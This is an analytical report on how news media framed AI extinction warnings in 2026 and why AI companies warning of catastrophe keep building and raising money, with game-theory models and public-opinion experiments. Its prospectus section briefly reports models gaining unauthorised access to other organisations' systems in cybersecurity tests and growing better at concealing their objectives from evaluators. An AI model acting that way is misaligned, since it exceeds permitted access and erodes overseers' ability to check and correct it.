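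The race with China turns a warning about AI into a warning about losing. Reporters asked Donald Trump on 10 September whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. His worry was the bad position the United States would be in if it failed to "win AI", and he put its lead over China at about a year. Within this frame a slowdown looks like part of the problem. (Whether it would really hand the lead to China is a question about chips, companies and treaties, and the frame takes the answer for granted.)

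Critics on the left often object that coverage of extinction risk draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Flux (2023) used the May 2023 New York Times headline as an example, with a caption criticizing the newspaper for directing attention to a "hypothetical future AI apocalypse" and away from the way AI entrenches oppression now. In the 27-country count, news outlets gave far more space to present harms than to existential ones. That weakens the objection as a description of overall coverage, but it may still hold for front pages and particular weeks, which the count can't show.

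Many of the images come from science fiction. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites TIME's June 2023 cover, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY" with the letters "AI" highlighted in "HUMANITY", and a headline about evil robots rising up "Like the Terminator!" The Nottingham survey describes a newspaper cartoon in which a woman reads the headline "AI could destroy humanity" and her partner replies, "Doing our job already". In the UK, Horvathova's London School of Economics dissertation, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, examines who promotes the extinction story in the news and whose voices are missing.

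The Terminator is a bad guide to the argument about AI risk because it presents the danger as machines that have bodies and hate people. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a system that hates no one but needs the resources people live on, and the swarm of agents Amodei describes is software. Readers who dismiss the film's robots as absurd have not yet considered either concern.

### "Doomer" and "hype"

Commentators can quickly reject the warning by calling the speaker a "doomer". In the narrow sense, the word means someone who thinks catastrophe is inevitable, but people also use it for anyone who takes the risk seriously, including those who think sensible policy would prevent it. Someone could share Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and still expect humanity to survive.

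"Hype" describes the claim, and it can refer to promises as well as threats. A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. *Talking existential risk into being*, an academic paper that draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, treats the extinction argument as part of AI hype and questions its scientific basis. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) goes further and calls the extinction thesis an "ideological distraction" from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. El Louadi also argues that a speculative bubble in AI investment inflated the thesis.

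El Louadi wrote in November 2025, using the record of 2023 to 2025, and so could not consider the Hugging Face breach or the companies' later reports about automated research. The reasoning also has a gap. Showing that a claim suits powerful companies, or that it spread during a bubble, helps explain why people hear it so often but doesn't show that it is false.

Freethink argues that two communities have shaped the discussion of AI risk, and that journalists should disclose this to their readers. One is the rationality community, whose members try to improve their own reasoning. The other is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. This is a reasonable request, and the same standard would apply to people who earn their living selling AI.

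It's less clear that journalists simply spread hype. Researchers from Manchester and Groningen examined AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They found fascination with systems such as ChatGPT, but also a more critical approach than earlier accounts had assumed, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*.

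Some people who worry about AI risk also dislike the sensational coverage. In January, Amodei complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top" in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. He wrote that they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought this made a backlash inevitable and helped turn the subject into a cultural quarrel. By 2025–2026, AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions. He defined "doomerism" broadly, as thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way", and asked people to avoid it.

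The four content analyses can't be used to test this complaint, because they counted articles on news sites and not posts by individuals. Amodei's account of the backlash is also an impression, and he has an interest in separating himself from louder voices. In September he said that Anthropic's own warnings had brought accusations of "hype" and "doomerism", so his more careful tone had not prevented them.

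Amodei's January essay almost immediately received the kind of coverage he was complaining about. He had written that nothing in it was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called it "Anthropic's warning to the world" in its headline and opened by saying he was warning of an imminent "real danger" of civilisation-level damage without smart, speedy intervention. A day later in Fortune, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay "more for his remedies than his warnings", leading with what Entman calls the remedy where Axios had led with the problem.

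### Coxon and Hubinger in the headlines, 9 to 16 September 2026

All four content analyses end by October 2024, so they don't include coverage from 2026. The week after Coxon's resignation provides a detailed example of what happens to a claim as it spreads.

Coxon posted seven paragraphs on X on the evening of 8 September. In a sentence that became famous, and that Constantin quotes, he said that people developing AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", about three years away. Hubinger replied that the chance of extinction within a decade, by 2036, was above 10%. This was a personal estimate, whereas Coxon was reporting what other people believed could happen.

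Coxon was describing what his former colleagues believed, but some news coverage presented the belief as his own. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, from India's Free Press Journal, put the most alarming words first in the headline and Coxon's name after them, with no sign that he was describing his colleagues' views. The entertainment site Comic Sands also attributed the warning to him in *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), and called his post an "Alarming Rant". A Reuters article, published by BNN Bloomberg as *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), said that Coxon himself had "warned AI could kill us all by the end of the decade".

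Coxon was obviously worried too, so nobody misrepresented which side he was on. But by dropping the words "earnestly believe", these versions reduced his statement to another prediction about AI. They lost the more newsworthy part, his accusation that people were continuing to build something they themselves thought might kill everyone.

Some outlets also omitted or changed the time span. TechSpot's headline, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), gave no date. In Pakistan, The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) changed "by the end of the decade" to "within a decade", which moved Coxon's date from about 2030 to 2036. Reuters kept both periods but put them in neighbouring sentences and wrote that Hubinger had "echoed" Coxon's warning, so a hurried reader could easily attach the 10% to the earlier date.

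That would be a large mistake, because a probability of extinction means very little without the period it covers. If the chance were exactly 10% over ten years and the yearly risk were constant, the chance of surviving the 3.3 years to the end of 2029 would be 0.9 raised to the power 0.33, or about 96.6%. The risk by that date would be about 3.4%, roughly a third of the ten-year figure. Hubinger did not say how the risk was distributed, and someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 would put more of it in the early years.

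The News International also attributed Hubinger's estimate to Anthropic. The line under its headline referred to a response from Princeton researchers to "Anthropic's admission of a greater than 10% extinction risk". The article itself correctly said that Hubinger "personally estimates" the probability. Anthropic had not adopted the number, and calling it an "admission" makes an uncertain guess sound like a fact the company had been hiding.

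The same article acknowledged that the researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had not responded to the figure either. They had published an essay arguing that alignment alone could not make AI safe and that people also needed monitoring, better cyber defences and plans for recovering from attacks. The article described them as rejecting both fatalism and dismissiveness, a position that is hard to convey in a headline about an extinction event.

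Some coverage kept the details. Constantin's report for the technology site The Next Web included the words "earnestly believe", named Hubinger as the source of the estimate and gave its ten-year period. It also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who had told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not unreasonable". Hinton's remark is weaker support than an independent estimate of 10% would be, because he only declined to rule the figure out.

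Most of the damage was in headlines and summaries, which have room for perhaps a dozen words. Meanwhile, the post kept spreading. Hopkins reported 104 million views on 9 September, and The News International reported 156 million a week later.

### How a slowdown became a pause

Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday 12 September. On Tuesday the Reuters article opened by saying that the heads of America's leading AI labs had come together "to call for a pause in the technology's development". It named Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. BNN Bloomberg's page title, "Why are tech companies pausing new developments?", implied that a pause had already begun.

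Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," adding that progress would "still seem fast" and that pacing did not mean halting model training. Altman made the same distinction on X that weekend, writing that pacing didn't mean stopping AI development but that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be," according to The Express Tribune's *AI risks to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026). Nothing in Musk's three-word endorsement suggests he wanted a pause.

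"Came together" is generous too, since Altman and Musk had each responded to an essay that Amodei published on his own website.

Reuters may have used "pause" because it is short and had been the familiar word for this debate since the open letter of 2023. Further down, Reuters accurately reported Amodei's reason, which was his fear that self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. But this distinction separates the companies from the campaigners. Readers of the Reuters version could conclude that Altman now supported the kind of halt he had criticised in 2023. Opponents of a halt could attack Amodei for a policy he had rejected in his essay.

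Other American outlets did not use the word. The American Conservative, a right-leaning magazine, published a short report online that same Saturday afternoon, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026), which quoted all three men and offered no opinion. Its opening oddly credits the call to "Elon Musk and two other technology CEOs", although Musk had contributed three words and Amodei nearly 4,000. On the entertainment trade site TheWrap, Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, asked whether the companies had "finally come to their senses", listed the three steps of Amodei's plan and noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

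### The same event from Pakistan and China

Editors could present the same weekend's news very differently, though a few articles can't represent a country's press. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, ran agency copy from Los Angeles that presented the warnings as the revival of an old debate. It kept Amodei's qualification that a swarm of agents "might" be able to take over the internet. It also included an objection missing from Day's report, that people had disabled some of the guardrails before the AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved. It was less reliable about the people involved, referring to "two former Anthropic safety researchers" who had aired their concerns days earlier. If it meant Coxon and Hubinger, the description was wrong, because Coxon had worked on pre-training and Hubinger had not left.

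*Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported on a foreign ministry briefing. The spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served no one's interest, and called for open and inclusive development of AI.

Xinhua described Amodei's request more accurately than Reuters had, as a call to slow the rate at which companies advance their models. But it attributed the call to "mounting fears of misuse", while Amodei had cited recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face breach. Xinhua's report mentions neither loss of control nor extinction.

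Xinhua presented fear and rivalry as the problem and cooperation on development as the remedy, while Trump that week was concerned about falling behind China and wanted to win.

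## Why do companies that warn of extinction keep building and raising money?

Within ten weeks of Amodei's call for slower development, Anthropic raised nearly $118 billion by selling shares, after warning buyers in writing that AI could threaten humanity's existence. People usually give one of four explanations for this kind of behaviour: the companies sincerely think a careful builder is better than a careless one, competition leaves them little choice, talk of danger is good marketing, or they want rules that would burden their rivals. Competition best explains what the companies do, and sincere belief explains much of what their staff say. The evidence for the other two is weaker but not negligible. Securities law also explains some of the most alarming language.

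### Spending and fundraising in 2026

Five companies expected in October to make up to $828 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. The money pays for data centres, chips and other infrastructure, much of it for AI. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, accounts for up to $88 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked the forecasts of the other four:

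| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (an estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

These four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the software company Oracle have also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, leases and energy, according to a Bloomberg total cited by Stanciuc (2026). Of these five companies, only Microsoft generated more cash from its operations in the third quarter than it invested, so the others had to draw on savings or find outside money.

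Anthropic is smaller but has grown fast. In late September Reuters saw a leaked draft of its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose almost twelvefold in 2025, to $4.6 billion, while the operating loss grew to $8.06 billion. The company had committed to spending $518 billion on computing and infrastructure. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. The draft set out a path to a value above $2 trillion and included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

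In November Anthropic sold its shares at a lower final price of $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced that the public offering brought in about $93.5 billion, including a small amount for existing shareholders who sold, and that seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. One of the seven was Google, which both competes with Anthropic and supplies much of its computing.

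OpenAI had more trouble raising money that autumn. At the end of September, Altman said it would delay its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. By late October it had accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion, in a round led by the investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. It then cut its target to about $20 billion. By 7 November it had raised $11 billion, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

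### What moved AI shares

The calls for a slowdown moved some share prices, but investors treated the calls as news about demand for chips. On Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Nvidia closed down 3.3%, its rival AMD 4% and the memory-chip maker Micron about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, which would be hard to explain if traders had come to fear extinction. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that investors were separating the companies that need endless spending on AI infrastructure from those that could profit by cutting it.

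The larger falls came later and had other causes. On 30 October the Nasdaq index fell 2.9%, and its 100 largest companies lost more than $1 trillion in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall partly to the scale of AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. That week, investors had also begun to doubt that all the data centres and chips would pay off, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), a report on the finance site HedgeCo.Net. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* that the sell-off continued into November.

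Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, and its warnings do not seem to have deterred buyers. The company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but charged more. On the first day of trading, the shares closed 17% above the offer price while American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The $1.5 trillion valuation was well below the $2 trillion in the draft, but OpenAI's valuation also fell that autumn, though it had published no prospectus. The general sell-off is therefore a more likely cause of Anthropic's lower valuation than talk of extinction.

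The fact that these companies can raise money is weak evidence about whether investors believe the warnings. If AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares become worthless, but so does every other investment, so selling them offers no protection. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might therefore pay about the same for the shares as someone who puts it at zero.

### The case for a careful builder

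Amodei's own explanation is that the danger depends on who builds AI and how. In the second of his "pacing" essays, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Several companies can build powerful AI, so he thinks a careful one lowers the risk for everybody. It can make its own models safer, publish safety methods that others can copy, and press rivals to match its practices. He calls this the "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

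Whether a careful company lowers the risk by joining the race depends on numbers that nobody has. If a careless company would run a 20% risk of catastrophe and a careful one 10%, a careful newcomer with an even chance of building powerful AI first would lower the expected risk from 20% to 15%. But a newcomer also makes every company rush. If rushing adds six percentage points to the risk from either company, the expected risk rises to 21%, and the world would have been safer without the newcomer. Amodei acknowledges a "real tension" here. His strategy works best for the leading company, but a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

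If sincere belief in the risk drives Anthropic, we would expect its staff to express that belief even when it does them no good, and the company to sometimes give up money for it. There is fair evidence for both. Jacob Coxon described his former colleagues' fears while accusing the company of recklessness, so he had no obvious motive to flatter them. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that in February 2026 Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. That dispute had little to do with extinction, but it shows Anthropic accepting the loss of a large customer.

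Other facts count against the idea that belief comes first. Anthropic released a more powerful version of its Opus model about two weeks after Amodei's essay, and it also went ahead with its public offering. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman, whose sincerity Karpf doubts, did delay OpenAI's public offering, though the company's trouble raising money suggests that safety may not have been the only reason.

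A more basic problem is that anyone can believe they are the careful builder. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control advanced AI. Several of its employees left over disagreements about its direction and founded Anthropic in 2021. Each group had reasons to think it would do better than the last, and each added another competitor. The belief is also very hard to test, since it can justify both slowing down and speeding up. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade him.

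### Competition between two companies

Competition can keep a company building even when its leaders would rather slow down. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* cited "intense competitive pressure", and Axios compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. In a simple example, two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company.

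| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Company A does better by racing whether company B slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by slowing down. A promise to slow down would not help, because each company would gain by breaking it.

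This table leaves out catastrophe. Suppose that once either company races, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each of them 20. That is an expected cost of 2 for both, including the one that held back. Subtracting 2 from every outcome with a racer in it gives a different game:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

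Now if B slows down, A does better by slowing down too (3 instead of 2), so an agreement would hold without enforcement. But if B races, A still does better by racing (0 instead of −1), so each company needs to know what the other is doing. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* − (1 − *p*) from slowing down and 2*p* from racing. Slowing down is better only when *p* is more than one half. Inspectors can raise *p* by confirming to A that B is keeping its word, which is why Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators.

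The second table also depends on both companies taking the risk seriously. With a loss of 20, racing against a restrained rival is worse than restraint once the risk it adds exceeds 5%. A chief executive who estimates that added risk at 2% is still playing the first game, whatever the rival believes. Warnings from inside the companies could therefore do some good just by persuading rivals that the risk is serious.

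Another assumption is that a second racer adds no danger. People who say that somebody else will build it anyway are assuming this. If the second racer doubled the expected harm to 4, both companies would get −2 by racing, and either would do better to slow down alone and get −1. Anthropic's critics and defenders often disagree about how much danger a second racer adds, without saying so.

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a more detailed version. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with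 an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that the leader is ahead by *d*, and the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the probability of avoiding disaster. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is *d*/*e* (up to a maximum of 1). With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.25, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

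A longer lead leaves a company more room for safety, which gives some support to Amodei's view that it helps for a careful company to be ahead. Hostility between company heads is also dangerous in itself. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams can increase the danger, so founding a new company to make AI safer could have the opposite effect. They also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, since knowing how strong a rival is can intensify a race. This finding doesn't count against inspectors, because the teams in their model cannot make agreements, and confirming that a rival is keeping its promise can end a race.

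Real companies face a financial pressure that neither model includes. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing commitments had reached $750 billion in the final prospectus. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Each such contract makes a later slowdown more expensive. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' interests against its mission of developing AI responsibly (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Its directors can therefore defend giving up some profit for safety. Competition makes restraint costly but not impossible, and OpenAI paused its own training for a time after the Hugging Face breach.

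### Why companies can't simply agree

If the second table is right, the companies should agree to slow down and then check on each other, but American competition law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a plain agreement to limit output as illegal, whatever the reason for it. A promise by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to hold back more capable models could look like such an agreement.

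Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court said that believing competition is dangerous cannot justify agreeing to avoid it. A judge might be more lenient about an agreement to prevent a catastrophe, but company lawyers would not want to take that risk.

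Antitrust law allows each company to slow down on its own. Rivals can also lobby together for legislation, and they can usually share safety research or work on technical standards. Congress could also pass an exemption. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before addressing AI safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), whereas Amodei wants government help to coordinate the companies. They are partly talking about different measures. A company can invite evaluators in or improve its testing without any agreement, but a common limit on the rate of progress is much harder to adopt without one, because each company would have to trust the others to observe it.

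### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if their dangerous abilities outpaced its safety measures, even if competitors did not pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not have helped anyone while competitors were racing ahead. According to TIME, the new policy kept a narrower promise to delay development if the company's leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

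This is what one would expect from the second table. Slowing down while a rival races is the worst outcome for a company, so it replaces a promise to stop with a promise to stop under certain conditions. Anthropic's June proposal for a coordinated, verifiable pause follows the same logic. The change in the promise also fits the careful-builder argument, since a careful company that stops would leave AI development to the others.

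But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business. Whatever the motive, the episode is a good reason not to rely on a company's voluntary commitments. Karpf makes the same point about Amodei's newer proposals, saying he expects Anthropic to revise them whenever they interfere with its plans.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center, which had also organised the one-sentence statement that Amodei signed in 2023, accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise as evidence. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster development, and included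 the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

Amodei responds to such charges in general terms in his essay that month. He denies that the Race to the Top means beating careless developers to powerful AI, and writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He admits to "many mistakes" but thinks the company's record supports the strategy. Outsiders can't easily judge this, because they can see which models Anthropic released but seldom what it held back or for how long.

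The statement's claim about the broken promise is well supported. The statement is less useful for comparing companies, because the label "not a safe AI company" could apply to every frontier developer. The label matters mostly because Anthropic has always presented itself as the exception.

### Danger as advertising

Sceptics who think the warnings advertise a product's power often call them "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021 for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. He was mainly thinking of academics and journalists who accept a company's boasts and turn them into warnings. Applying the word to companies that issue the warnings themselves stretches his meaning, though the effect on readers may be similar.

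Quartz called Amodei's January essay a "positioning statement" for a company that claimed to be the only one worrying out loud. It said the argument might be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade", since Anthropic updated its chatbot the same day. The timing is weak evidence of a marketing motive, because AI companies release updates so often that an essay published on almost any day would coincide with one.

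A better test is whether the warnings change when frightening people could cost the company money. If the warnings are advertising, they should become vaguer in front of regulators and investors, and they should stress the product's power rather than its faults. The State of AI, a news site, argued in September that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss because it set the company apart from its competitors. The site expected that to change when Anthropic had to state its view in a document that its officers and directors would sign.

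Anthropic repeated the warning in its prospectus. The risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, and much of it is unflattering. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It reported that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. It's hard to see how a company gains by saying that it may lose the ability to check its own products, even if a model that can hack might impress a customer.

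Anthropic changed its emphasis when it was selling to investors. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that in a video shown to potential investors, Amodei said "we can create an age of miracles" if people do this right, and that the company had to manage the risks carefully. The company evidently expected an optimistic message to sell more shares than a frightening one. Its warnings have also made it enemies in Washington, and Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" for Trump's supporters. Marketing may well influence the timing and wording of Anthropic's warnings, but it fits the evidence badly as the main reason for them.

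### What the law makes a company disclose

The prospectus is weaker evidence of sincerity than it appears, because every company that sells shares to the American public must describe the important risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the document contains a serious falsehood or leaves out something they needed to know. A written warning also helps protect the company in court if the risk materialises. Lawyers therefore tend to include anything that might matter.

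Anthropic's lawyers would have had trouble leaving extinction out of the prospectus. Amodei had put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and Evan Hubinger's estimate was also public. An investor who later lost money could have asked why the prospectus did not mention its chief executive's public warnings. On 10 September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) offered joke risk factors, including one in which the company could not determine whether its work was "a Good or Bad Idea". Six weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged in the real prospectus that there was concern about existential risk even "within our organization".

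Disclosure law can explain why Anthropic's prospectus includes a risk its leaders had discussed for years, but not why they had been discussing it. If the law explained everything, other AI companies should issue similar warnings when they sell shares. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes, though SpaceX also reports to investors and Musk has issued stark warnings of his own.

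In one admission that bears directly on competition, Anthropic told investors that its success depends on having the best models, and that those models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Here a company in the race describes the same problem that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did.

### Rules that burden rivals

The last explanation is that companies warn of catastrophe to obtain regulation that suits them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and of harming start-ups. Regulatory capture means that an industry or a company comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. If this is the motive, we should expect a company to propose rules that it already meets and that others would find expensive, and to resist any that would cost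 it more than its rivals.

Karpf, who has very different politics from Sacks, agrees with the first part of this. He argues that Anthropic has consistently called for regulation, but only for kinds that give it an advantage, such as rules that make others adopt its own testing and auditing. The principles for legislation in Amodei's November essay partly support his argument. Three of the five are risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, all of which Anthropic already practises in some form.

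He also doubts that the evaluators would be independent. If they earn much less than the engineers they work beside, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn as much, the money would have to come from funders who are also invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He would prefer the government to enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause, as Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, has suggested. Unlike a testing requirement, liability would cost Anthropic nothing in advance but could be ruinous after an accident.

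Two facts count against regulatory capture as the main motive. First, as Amodei pointed out in his 2025 reply to Sacks, the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so it spared the start-ups that Anthropic was supposedly trying to harm. Second, the remaining two principles in his November essay are limits on speed, to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace the frontier as a whole. Such limits mostly restrict the leading company, which by several measures was Anthropic. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

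A leading AI company can also benefit from a limit on the pace of development if it slows every developer equally, because competitors would find it harder to overtake. A limit that applies only to the most advanced models would let them catch up. Amodei's motives matter less here than which kind of limit a legislature would write and whether the companies help write it.

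## Does talk of extinction change what the public believes or wants?

Reading about extinction makes people a little more likely to believe that AI could cause it. Experiments have found no consistent evidence that it makes them worry less about bias, fraud or lost jobs. Talk of extinction has probably done less to change what people want. Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the warnings of autumn 2026, and very few count AI among the issues that matter most to them.

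### The distraction argument

The open letter of March 2023 cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, and four of that paper's authors rejected the letter within days. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that AI's harms "are real and present" and result from the actions of the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters'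 *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

The journal *Nature* took a similar view in an editorial that year. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply in a peer-reviewed journal, quotes the editorial's judgement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

The argument combines several claims that talk of extinction might use up the public's capacity for worry, newspaper space or legislators' time, and might shift blame from companies to machines. The claim about newspapers looks weak, since present harms received far more coverage than existential risks between 2022 and 2024. Researchers have tested the claim about worry directly.

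### What happened when people read extinction headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They preregistered the experiments by recording their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The February study had 3,000 American participants, the May study had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June study had 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited all the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

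One group read five headlines about AI's existential risks, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated statements about each kind of outcome on up to three measures: whether AI would cause it or be capable of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

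The table gives the change in average ratings among people who read the existential headlines. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for running many tests.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
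| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
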